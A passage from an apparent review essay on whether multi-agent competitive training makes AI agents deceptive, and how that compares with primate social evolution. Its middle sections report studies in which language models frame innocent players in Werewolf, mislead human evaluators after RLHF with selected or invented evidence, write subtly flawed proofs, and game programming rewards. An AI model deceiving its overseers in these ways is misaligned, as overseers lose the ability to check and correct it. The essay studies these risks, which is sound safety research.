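The Werewolf case is the easiest to settle, because researchers can change the game without training a new model. Suppose the four remaining players are the wolf and three villagers named Ann, Ben and Tom, and only Tom will vote. The wolf knows all three villagers are innocent and can accuse either Ann or Ben.

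There are at least three possible explanations for a false accusation. The wolf may be repeating a habit copied from records of other games. It may have learned that people tend to vote for whoever is accused. Or it may estimate what Tom believes and accuse Ann to make him think she is the wolf.

One test varies whether Tom can know the truth. The moderator writes a note proving that either Ann or Ben, chosen at random, is innocent. The wolf always reads the note and learns whether it reached Tom or got lost. If the wolf tracks Tom's beliefs, it should accuse the other villager when the note arrives but have no reason to spare the cleared one when the note is lost. A wolf that has merely learned not to accuse players whom notes clear will spare that player in both conditions. In 100 games with lost notes, a wolf with no preference would nearly always accuse the cleared player between 40 and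 60 times. As with the screen test for rivals' beliefs, an unfamiliar variation, such as a note that arrives in a language Tom can't read, would help rule out simpler rules.

Another test removes the wolf's incentive to lie. The moderator announces that Ann will leave the game however Tom votes, and that the wolf loses a point for making an accusation. The penalty is necessary because without it, the wolf would lose nothing by continuing to accuse people. This test applies Ward and colleagues' intention test to a conversation.

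In a third test, the wolf can no longer speak, but it can now show Tom one of four true entries from the game's log. One makes Ann look guilty, one points to the wolf, and two are irrelevant. Whiten and Byrne wanted this kind of evidence from primates, a new deceptive act that works only because of how the target will respond to it.

| Change to the game | Copied habit | Rule about votes | Estimate of Tom's beliefs |
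|---|---|---|---|
| The note reaches Tom or gets lost | Same accusations in both conditions | Same accusations in both conditions | Spares the cleared player only when Tom has the note |
| Ann leaves anyway and accusing costs a point | Accuses as before | Stops | Stops |
| The wolf can only show Tom a log entry | No preference for the misleading entry | No preference until reward teaches one | Prefers the misleading entry from the first game |

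A wolf that stopped making costly accusations when the vote no longer mattered, but ignored whether Tom had the note, would intend Tom's decision in Ward and colleagues' sense and still be at level 1. The researchers should keep the model's weights fixed and start every game with a fresh prompt, or the wolf could learn the right response during the test. They also need to test the same changes with the model playing an honest villager. If the villager also keeps making costly accusations after the vote is fixed, the model has probably misunderstood the new rule, and the researchers can infer little about deception from the wolf's behaviour.

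### What is easier and harder with machines

D'Isa and colleagues had to use the design of burrows to infer what their mice might have learned. Researchers who train an agent can save every game and reward, then search the record for situations like the test. Whiten and Byrne held that no single observation could be definitive, partly because it might be a coincidence, but researchers can repeat an event exactly with a trained agent. He et al., for example, compared versions of their model on 720 fixed starting positions.

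Researchers can also look for a lie inside an artificial agent's network, but they must separate lying from having a reason to lie. A probe trained on wolves' lies and villagers' true statements might learn only to recognise wolves. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a Werewolf data set that avoids this by including wolves who say nothing false and villagers who state a falsehood, with 1,673 examples of each of the four combinations. However, the villagers' falsehoods all come from replays in which the model was instructed to lie, so a probe could still confuse lying with following that instruction.

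Identifying an agent's honest repertoire is a bigger problem. Observers can learn what a baboon's alarm posture usually means by watching the group, but in a training experiment, researchers decide how often an agent has a reason to lie. He and colleagues tested their models in equal numbers of games on the hidden side and the majority side, so the frequency of lies partly reflects that choice. Players also rarely remember one another between games, so they lack the familiar audience that keeps deception rare among primates. Researchers could instead use the same model's behaviour in an honest role as the baseline, but a wolf and a villager see different prompts and may behave differently for reasons unrelated to deception.

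With language models, imitation is another explanation for almost any result. Before reinforcement learning, He and colleagues trained their models to copy the winning side's turns in 292 games played by stronger models, which had learned from human writing. A false accusation may therefore be copied from models that had copied it from people. Even success with the new channel would be less impressive than in a chimpanzee, because the model was probably trained on many detective stories in which someone plants misleading evidence. Small agents trained from random networks avoid this problem, but they would need a version of the test that doesn't depend on language.

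Asking the model why it made the accusation would not settle the matter. Ying and colleagues report that bidding agents sometimes justified their deception and sometimes denied it, and they interpret some denials as self-deception. But a model can produce a denial simply because denials usually follow accusations in human writing, whether or not it represents what it did. Its explanation also needs to be tested, since it may itself be deceptive in a game that rewards lying.

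## Whether deception learned against AI opponents works on human overseers

A language model that frames an innocent player in Werewolf has misled other programs in a game. This would matter far more if the model also misled human overseers, the people who evaluate, correct or authorise its actions.

Both the skill and the inclination to deceive would have to carry over from games against AI opponents to work under human overseers. A trick that fools a program may not fool a person, and a model that can mislead people may have no tendency to do so outside the game. Suppose a model trained on Werewolf now keeps a company's accounts and makes a costly mistake. To test its skill, we could tell it to hide the mistake and see whether the person checking the accounts notices. To test its inclination, we could leave out that instruction and see whether it reports the mistake.

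### Winning against an unfamiliar opponent

In a study by He and colleagues, Werewolf players learned to accuse other players they knew to be innocent. The researchers also tested whether such play works on a new opponent. All the games have hidden roles, with a majority side and a hidden side. In each training game, one Qwen3-4B player learned while frozen copies of the same model filled the rest of its team. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side.

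The trained model then played whole teams in the three training games and three new ones. Its opponents were Gemma and a model it had never played against, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the percentage of games it won, with each figure based on 360 games.

| Side | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma (familiar) | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
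| Majority | Qwen3.8 (new) | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hidden | Gemma (familiar) | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8 (new) | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

After 180 updates of reinforcement learning, the majority side gained about 16 points against each opponent. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8. The 360 games were enough to detect a gain that large, but not necessarily one of a few points. Qwen3.8 may be harder to fool, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because the majority side improved as much against it as against Gemma. He and colleagues conclude that the learned deception adapts to the training opponent and suggest training against a more varied pool.

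The imitation stage fits this explanation. The model copied winning turns from games against nine different opponents, which raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8, a new opponent, by almost 11 points. Practice against Gemma alone added nothing to that gain.

Some of the hidden side's improvement did not come from deception. In Resistance, spies can secretly play a card that makes a mission fail. They did so on 64 per cent of missions after imitation and 98 per cent after 180 updates. In Chameleon, a hidden player who gets caught can still win by guessing the secret word, and the share of these guesses that were correct rose from 78 to 92 per cent.

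The model's lies also changed. Hidden players framed a known innocent in 22 per cent of their speeches after imitation, 34 per cent after 180 updates and 40 per cent after 240. Over the same period, knowingly false statements fell from 13 to 7 per cent. He and colleagues interpret this as a move towards accusations that no one can disprove from the game's record.

Other tricks, such as copying opponents, look unlikely to work on people. At one point in training, 45 per cent of the hidden side's speeches nearly copied something an opponent had said. In one game of Chameleon, the hidden player repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then a third player's accusation almost word for word, and the group voted out an innocent player. A person might well have noticed the copying, but no people took part in any of the games.

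He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one policy controlling both teams. After 40 updates, it won 68.6 per cent of the time when it played the training games against Gemma, an opponent it had not trained against. Near update 90 it collapsed, producing text until it reached the length limit, and restarting it did not help. The experiment therefore can't show whether a deceiver would learn more general methods if the players trying to catch it kept improving too.

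### Conversations outside the game

To find out whether the behaviour spread beyond games, He and colleagues used *AI-LieDar* (2024), a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide something, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the assistant's answers. A partial lie means concealing the problem or equivocating about it, and falsification means denying it. The table gives the percentage of 290 conversations in each category.

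| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Training on games that reward deception did not make the model clearly less truthful, since the small fall in truthful answers after imitation was not statistically significant. The main change was in how the model misled the other speaker. Falsification fell from 47 to 31 per cent, and partial lies rose from 27 to 45 per cent. This resembles the change in the games, where framing replaced plain falsehoods.

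An overseer who compares a model's statements with the facts will catch a false denial, but may miss an evasive answer because it may contain nothing false. An overseer who knows this can at least ask a direct question.

The cause of the shift is uncertain. It was largest after 240 updates, when the model was already playing worse in unfamiliar games and took no action on about 4 per cent of its turns, which may account for a few of the partial lies. He and colleagues did not train a comparison model that played only honest roles, so we can't tell whether practice at deceiving caused the shift or whether any long training on conversational games would have done the same. The situation also matters. In the original *AI-LieDar* experiments, removing the motives for lying raised the rate of truthful answers by about 40 per cent.

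### Games against people

Some agents trained without human opponents, such as the poker programs and DeepNash, beat people at games of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes another agent, Solly, which learned a reduced form of Liar's Poker through self-play and matched elite human players. It succeeded with bids that misrepresented its hand. The paper nonetheless rates the relevance of this skill outside the game as negligible, because it depends on a fixed list of legal bids, known hand sizes and a rule that settles every challenge by revealing the truth.

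Werewolf is closer to ordinary conversation. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to propose several different statements or actions and trained a small network to choose among them. The network trained against current and past versions of itself and against language-model agents with various fixed playing styles. The researchers then recruited 160 people, who knew which players were machines.

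Playing as a werewolf among six humans, the trained agent won 67 per cent of its games, compared with 54 per cent for an untrained language-model agent and 66 per cent for a human in the same position. Against six copies of the trained agent, the corresponding figures were 70, 61 and 67 per cent. The trained agent's advantage over the untrained one was therefore at least as large against people as against AI players, the opposite of the result for He and colleagues' hidden side.

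A more varied set of training opponents may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report margins of error of 6 points for the trained agent and 8 for the untrained one, so the two ranges overlap. The extra wins may not have come from better lies either. The trained agent had learned to pick its first victim almost at random, so the player who can save someone could not guess whom to save.

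The results of Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the alliance game Diplomacy, show that a high score can be a misleading measure of skill at negotiation and trickery. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, which many people took as proof that it had mastered both.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested that belief in 24 games between Cicero and human players, and Cicero won 20. To measure persuasion, they recorded the moves each player intended before talking and checked whether the player switched to a move that someone else had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in only 10.9 per cent. By an automatic measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people,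 while people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to one another. These commitment rates are rough, because about half of the broken commitments flagged were errors.

Cicero's success came mainly from its moves. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero also chose its moves before writing messages to match them, so its design gave it little opportunity to learn deception. Neither its victories nor its weak persuasion is therefore good evidence about whether deceptive skill transfers to people.

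The human players were bad judges of honesty. They thought 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than they did. People marked 45 of their own messages to one another as lies, and the recipients spotted five. The players were much better at recognising Cicero. Their guesses about which players were Cicero improved from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and people who had met it before did best.

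Knowing that an opponent is a machine could matter because people treat machines differently. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) found, in a bidding experiment with 1,395 participants, that people held back against a rival described as an optimising machine. Overseers nearly always know they are overseeing an AI system, so results from games in which people think they are playing one another may not apply to them.

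### Persuasion without competitive training

Language models can influence people without having competed against other agents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind. The researchers instructed existing models to argue by providing information and did no multi-agent training.

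The models shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on another subject, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

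Much of this advantage came from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether listeners felt the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is worrying for oversight because a busy reviewer also has to decide what to check in long, fluent reports. But the listeners were survey volunteers with no duty to find errors, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, which can be honest.

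Five to ten months later, the models' influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points. This drop would do little to help an overseer who had already approved a payment or released software.

If models can already persuade people this well, competitive training could be dangerous without adding much skill. Making models more inclined to deceive could be enough, so the lack of evidence about inclination is the more serious gap.

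### When training targets the grader

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the overseer in roughly the position of an opponent. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second rates highly. A convincing wrong answer can therefore score as high as a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that models can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned bonuses for correct judgments. After training, they approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct.

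Evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of wrong answers before the model was trained with a reward based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and 70.2 per cent afterwards. After training, the model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

This experiment also involved transfer, because the models were trained against an automatic substitute for human evaluators and faced real people only in the test. For programming, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 easy tests per program, so Wen and colleagues' substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' decisions almost as strongly as those decisions correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). The exploits worked on people because the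 substitute missed the same kinds of errors that people did.

The results meet the definition of functional deception, but they don't show that the models represented their answers as false. The models were also small by today's standards, and their evaluators had little time. Automatic lie detection may miss flaws that a model wasn't deliberately trained to plant, because a probe that was nearly perfect at detecting deliberately trained flaws did no better than chance on these unintended ones.

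Wen and colleagues tested the same kind of task that the models had trained on. A model that learns to exploit one flawed reward might also become more willing to mislead people in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They report that learning to cheat caused some misaligned behaviour, but both models scored 0 per cent on their main measure of misalignment. In one model, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. These results show some sign of a wider change, but not of one that would make a model routinely deceive its overseers.

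### Training one model to fool another, then testing people

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* comes closest to a direct test. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether they were correct. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it had to write convincing wrong ones.

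The prover's reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the batch average. If a solution scored 2 points above average, a prover in the sneaky role gained 2 points if the solution was wrong and lost 2 if it was right. In the helpful role, the signs were reversed. The prover lost 1 point in either role for any solution that scored no better than average, so it always had to be convincing. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, much as other researchers have trained against pools of past opponents.

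Wrong solutions from early rounds contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. The verifier also became harder to fool, and newly trained attackers needed more and more practice to find a weakness in it.

The researchers then showed the solutions to people working under time pressure. People still caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but their accuracy fell from round to round. The wrong solutions had therefore become better at fooling people as well as the small model, even though no person had taken part in the contest. Kirchner and colleagues call this part a pilot with design flaws, so it supports only a cautious conclusion.

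The same training also helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers instead rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. A model can therefore confuse its overseers without any incentive to mislead them, so a fall in human accuracy does not prove deception.

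*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve a problem and a "translator" turn the solution into a proof that a verifier can check. The paper proves that, at equilibrium, the honest translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier can't be fooled. This guarantee would extend from the game's verifier to a human overseer only if the person judged proofs as well as that verifier does.

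The researchers instructed the sneaky prover to mislead, so the experiment tests how well it can deceive but not whether it would deceive without instruction. They also used the known answers to the mathematics problems to reward successful deception directly. A Werewolf player doesn't get such precise feedback on its lies.

### How far the skill is likely to carry over

One argument that this deception would transfer to people is that they share weaknesses with language models. Models learn from human writing, and developers often train automated graders to imitate human judgements, so an argument that misleads a model may also mislead a person. Results from Wen and colleagues and from Kirchner and colleagues support this. A second argument is that some methods need no knowledge of the target. The bidding agents' false promises, for example, would also work on a human client who could not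 check them.

A third, narrower argument comes from equilibrium play. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as it does against another equilibrium player, so an equilibrium bluffing rate learned by self-play also works on people. But overseers have more options than a player choosing among a few legal moves. They can ask for receipts, repeat a test, consult a colleague or switch the model off.

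Skill at deceiving AI opponents may not transfer to humans, because training favours whatever beats the opponents it provides. The program that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, and He and colleagues' hidden players gained nothing against a second language model, even though that model presumably resembles Gemma more closely than a person does. People also learn, as the players who returned to face Cicero did. The inclination to deceive may not transfer either. A game's prompt gives the model the role of a wolf that must not get caught, so the model may learn to lie only when it reads such a prompt, and ordinary work would then never trigger the behaviour.

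Some of the skill a model learns by deceiving AI opponents seems likely to transfer to humans when those opponents are varied or make the same mistakes as people. The evidence that this training makes a model more inclined to deceive its overseers is much weaker. No published study appears to have trained models only against AI opponents and then tested whether they deceived human overseers.

Such a study could train two copies of a model on hidden-role games against the same pool of opponents, with one copy playing every role and the other only the honest ones. Both would then prepare expense reports for people with the authority to reject them, and some reports would contain a mistake the model had made. If, when told to hide the mistake, the first copy got 40 per cent of its faulty reports approved and the second got 25 per cent, practice at deceiving would have made the model more skilful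 at deceiving overseers. If the two copies admitted their mistakes equally often without that instruction, the practice would not have made the model more inclined to deceive. The overseers should have the receipts in half of the cases, because a model that has learned to prefer claims that nobody can check may lose its advantage when overseers can check what it says.

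## How multi-agent training differs from primate social evolution

Learning programs that compete can acquire new behaviour, sometimes including deception. How much this reveals about primates depends on how closely the training resembles the evolutionary process that the Machiavellian hypothesis proposes. Gavrilets and Vose modelled that process mathematically in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), which makes it easier to see what an artificial test would have to include.

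### A model of the biological process

The model follows a group of 50 to 150 individuals in which males use learned strategies to compete for mates. Genes control two traits: learning ability, which determines how easily a male picks up a strategy, and cerebral capacity, which determines how many he can hold. Higher values of either trait reduce an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood. This represents the costs of a large brain, such as the energy it uses and the danger it adds to childbirth. The simulation repeats five processes:

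1. Males occasionally invent strategies. Each strategy gets a random value in contests, between 0 and 1, and a random complexity, and more valuable strategies tend to be more complex.
2. Other males copy a strategy. They do this faster if they are good learners, if the strategy is simple and if many males already use it. A male whose brain is full almost stops learning.
3. Males compete in pairs, and the one whose strategies have the higher total value is more likely to win.
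4. Males that win more contests father more offspring.
5. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, with rare mutations, and may die young because of the cost of their brains.

If a male's total exceeds his rival's by *D*, he wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*D*/2)). If he knows four strategies of average value (0.5 each) that none of his rivals know, *D* is 2 and he wins 73 per cent of his contests. With the default settings, he is then about 3.5 times as likely to father a given child as a male who wins half of his contests. Strategies that both contestants know cancel out, so a male always benefits from learning something new.

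Every run began with individuals that could neither learn nor store strategies, and almost nothing changed for thousands of generations. The ability to learn strategies and the capacity to store them are useless without each other, and either one alone only lowers survival. With realistic settings, it took 5,000 to 25,000 generations before mutations for both had lasted long enough for males to start learning from one another. Both traits then increased rapidly, reaching high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations before levelling off.

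Gavrilets and Vose attribute the levelling off to the cost of large brains. This explains why learning ability settled at an intermediate level. Capacity, however, rose close to the maximum the model allowed. In one set of runs, learning ability averaged 0.33 out of 1 and capacity 54.5 out of 64. Under the model's survival formula, an individual with these values has only a 10 per cent chance of dying young because of its brain. A higher cost might have stopped the growth much earlier.

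The strategies became simpler during the period of rapid growth. Complex strategies helped the males that knew them, but simple ones spread faster. The males therefore evolved brains that held more strategies, although these were on average easier to learn.

The model also omits much of what Humphrey described. Males don't remember one another, form alliances or favour relatives. A male's strength in contests is a single number, which rules out the cycling that held back Nolfi and Floreano's robots. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggests that the model might equally be viewed as a model of culture, because males copy their strategies from one another. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* argues that almost any learned skill could drive the evolution of larger brains if it is difficult, useful for reproduction and requires accurate copying. The model therefore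 shows that the Machiavellian process is plausible, but it doesn't show that the skills had to be Machiavellian.

### Comparing the ingredients

Most of the training experiments lack several features of primate life, some of which the model also lacks. Some of these differences make competition look more powerful than it would be among primates, and others make it look weaker.

| Primate groups | Typical training | Likely bias |
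|---|---|---|
| Companions know one another for years | Agents forget their opponents after each episode | Understates manipulation through relationships |
| Individuals choose partners and gain reputations | The training program assigns teams and opponents | Understates the demand for social skill |
| Companions are often relatives | Opponents share no interests | Overstates conflict |
| A larger brain uses more energy | A larger network costs the agent nothing | Overstates how much ability would evolve |
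| Inherited changes alter the ability to learn | The designer fixes the network's size and learning algorithm | Understates long-term growth, but skips the slow start |
| Individuals need scarce food and mates | Agents receive a reward for winning | Overstates competition |
| Every individual has its own brain | Agents often share one network | Overstates how easily skills accumulate |

When an episode ends, the network keeps general lessons about opponents but usually loses its memory of which opponent shared food or broke a promise. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish collective living, where individuals interact anonymously with whoever is nearby, from social relationships, where identity matters. Most competitive training resembles collective living. An agent can't benefit from befriending a companion now and exploiting it much later, so the absence of such behaviour is no evidence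 against the hypothesis. Crude cheating, however, is easier than it would be in a group whose members remember each other, because an agent's next victim knows nothing about its past.

An agent with an assigned partner doesn't have to attract allies or decide whom to trust. McNally and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model, where networks could only cooperate or defect. They suggest that intelligence evolved for simple reciprocity could make reputation, punishment and partner choice possible, which might then select for more intelligence. Players in Diplomacy can choose allies, but the alliances normally end with the game.

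**Kinship.** *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* gives agents simple genotypes and adds other agents' rewards to each agent's own, weighted by genetic similarity. For example, the genotypes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so each agent counts three quarters of the other's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 + 0.75 × 6 = 10.5 to each player, while exploiting a cooperator would be worth 7 + 0.75 × 1 = 7.75. Cooperating is also better against a defector, by 6.25 to 3.5. This follows Hamilton's rule from biology, which says that helping can persist if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. Here cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, so any relatedness above one fifth is enough.

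Agents trained without kinship have more reason to outwit their companions than members of a family group do. Leaving out kinship may also make intelligence more useful, since McNally and colleagues suspect that high relatedness can hinder its evolution by allowing unconditional cooperation to take over. Training agents in teams can have the opposite effect. Hiders in hide-and-seek share their whole reward, so they have no more reason to cheat one another than clones would.

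Training that ignores the energy neurons use can show that an ability helps an agent win, but not that the ability would be worth having in a primate. In *Investment vs. reward in a competitive knapsack problem*, Neumann and Gros (2021) trained networks of different sizes to compete for shared resources. They found that a network with *N*A neurons had a relative win rate of *N*A/(*N*A + *N*B) against one with *N*B. For example, if a win provides 100 units of energy, each neuron uses 0.1 and both competitors have 250 neurons, each wins half the time and gains 50 − 25 = 25 units on average. Growing to 300 neurons would raise a competitor's win rate to 54.5 per cent but reduce its gain to 24.5 units, so neither benefits from growing. If neurons used no energy, a competitor would always do better with more.

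Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the connections in a network whose size and learning algorithm stay the same. In the Machiavellian theory, competition also changes the learner, so later generations can learn things their ancestors could not. A fixed network may stop improving because it has run out of capacity, which would make competition look like a weaker driver of intelligence than it is. But the agent also starts with a working ability to learn, which took thousands of generations to evolve in Gavrilets and Vose's simulated populations. Training therefore provides little evidence about whether competition could start the process.

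An agent rewarded only for winning has to beat its rival, whereas a hungry primate can often go to another tree. Malthusian reinforcement learning is closer to primate conditions because successful groups grow and use up their food. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) goes further by removing the assigned reward and never resetting the world. Its agents reproduce according to an internal state that depends on the resources they consume, and they evolved sustainable collective foraging. A reward for winning resembles the mating contests in Gavrilets and Vose's model, but those contests are only part of primate life.

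When agents share a network, as in the hide-and-seek experiment, whatever one learns is available to all. A primate's trick is lost when the animal dies unless another has copied it, and complex tricks are harder to copy. Skills therefore accumulate more easily in these agents than they would in primates. Sharing a network could also reduce the need to understand different minds, since an agent can predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do in the copy's place.

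These biases don't fully cancel out. Typical training is a reasonably good test of whether a rival can make an agent learn something new, but a much worse test of whether long relationships would select for a more capable brain that uses more energy.

### The problem of pretraining

Language models pose a further problem because, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, human cultural evolution produced the data used to train the most capable programs. If rivalry made people deceitful and they then wrote about deceit, a language model starts with the results of the process that the experiment is supposed to reproduce. Such a model may have learned deception from human writing, so its deception can't show that competition creates deception in agents that had none.

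Pretraining exposes a model to human examples of deception, so deception looks easier to acquire through competition than it would be for an agent that started without them. Pretraining can also hide an effect of competition, because a model that already deceives often has little room to deceive more. Ying and colleagues' bidding agents, for instance, told falsehoods in most sessions before they revised their instructions. Developers also train many models to be honest, so if deception rises after competitive training, the model may have lost some of this restraint without learning anything new about how to deceive.

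Comparing equally trained models with and without competition can show whether competition changes their use of deception, but not where the deception came from. Removing stories about liars from the pretraining data would probably not settle the question of origin, because models could still learn deception from the excuses, flattery and haggling found throughout ordinary writing.

Networks that start with random connections, such as those of Floreano and colleagues' robots, can't have copied their behaviour from people. The same is true of McNally and colleagues' networks, some of which cooperated at first, then defected, and often cooperated again after many defections. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to deceive opponents about the network's strategy. They don't report testing whether the early cooperation misled any opponents, so it is only suggestive evidence of deception.

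### Cooperation and the physical environment

A simulation of rivalry, however accurate, would test only one explanation of primate intelligence. In McNally and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, selection for intelligence, in the form of larger networks, depended on how much cooperation already existed. One common type of network resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. Across generations, the prevalence of these networks correlated positively with selection for intelligence when at least half of all moves were cooperative (0.55), but slightly negatively when fewer were (−0.09).

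Outwitting others mattered throughout, but it produced the strongest selection for intelligence when there was cooperation to protect or exploit, probably because a network that responds to cooperation has little to gain when almost nobody cooperates. Less cooperative networks that responded to their partners drove this selection at first, and more cooperative ones did so later. Deception in primates may depend on cooperation in a similar way, as McNally and Jackson argue.

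Cooperation may also favour understanding other minds. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers what others are like and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. This agent led cooperation to emerge in their evolutionary simulations. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found that more despotic species were no better at mind-reading, although they might be expected to be better if harsh competition were its main source.

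*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) poses a more serious challenge. It models a female who divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. Her brain stores skills for obtaining energy, which she uses alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers used measured energy costs of brain tissue and searched for the mixture of these challenges that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

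| Challenge | Share in the best-fitting mixture |
|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | 30% |
| Against another individual | 0% |
| With a partner against another pair | 10% |

This mixture produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31. More cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. More competition between individuals sometimes made brains larger, but also left bodies smaller than those of modern humans. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that becoming more skilled brings less benefit when rivals improve too, whereas the challenge of finding food does not evolve in response.

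In some versions of the model, competition stopped the brain from growing. Large-brained rivals made energy so hard to obtain that individuals did better by reproducing early than by investing in a brain. This is the opposite of Humphrey's expectation that cleverer rivals would make cleverness more valuable.

This is good evidence that competition doesn't have to enlarge the brain, but the figure of 0 per cent is less certain. The females in this model compete for energy, while Gavrilets and Vose's males compete for mates, so the result doesn't rule out the mating version of the theory. McElreath also warns that the model leaves out cultural change and that some predictions are sensitive to details, such as how skill affects reproduction.

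The researchers chose the proportions of challenges to fit adult brain and body size, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes an updated version in which large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility. This version reproduces several features of human development but also makes some unlikely predictions. For example, it predicts that the brain of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

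Comparisons between living species also favour a mixed explanation. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between primate brain size and ecology, especially diet, and some evidence that sociality matters. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* used daily travel distance to measure foraging difficulty and population density to measure social difficulty. Density was generally the weaker predictor, but it was about as strong as distance for one of the two regions. Like the studies Byrne cites, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* links larger primate groups to larger brains, but such correlations can't show that group size drove brain growth, since large brains might make large groups possible.

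### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would give every agent its own network, with random initial connections, in a world that never resets. Agents would need food to survive and reproduce, and would get no reward for winning. Offspring would inherit, with mutations, the size of their parent's network and its way of learning. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) suggests a way to test the effect of tying energy use to network size, by comparing agents that all use 0.01 units of energy per time step with agents whose energy use rises with network size.

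The researchers could then run populations in four kinds of world. In the first, agents can steal one another's food but can't help one another. In the second, agents can't steal, but some food takes two of them to open. The third allows both stealing and joint feeding. In the fourth, each agent lives alone and food disappears on a schedule copied from the first world, so food is equally scarce but there are no other agents to outwit.

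Researchers would also vary whether companions can recognise one another, as in the group-size test proposed earlier. In the world with both stealing and joint feeding, agents would look the same for life in one version and change appearance daily in the other.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Larger networks among thieves than among solitary agents | Rivals select for intelligence beyond the effect of scarce food |
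| Larger networks with stealing and joint feeding than with stealing alone | Cooperation strengthens the ratchet |
| Smaller networks with joint feeding alone than in solitary life | Partners' skills replace an individual's own |
| Larger networks when agents can recognise one another | Lasting relationships add to the demand for intelligence |

Network size alone would not be enough to measure the agents' intelligence, since a large network may be badly organised. Researchers should also test the evolved agents on unfamiliar foraging problems and with unfamiliar companions. To look for deception, they could let only some agents know where a piece of food is hidden, then see whether an agent that knows behaves differently in front of companions that don't.

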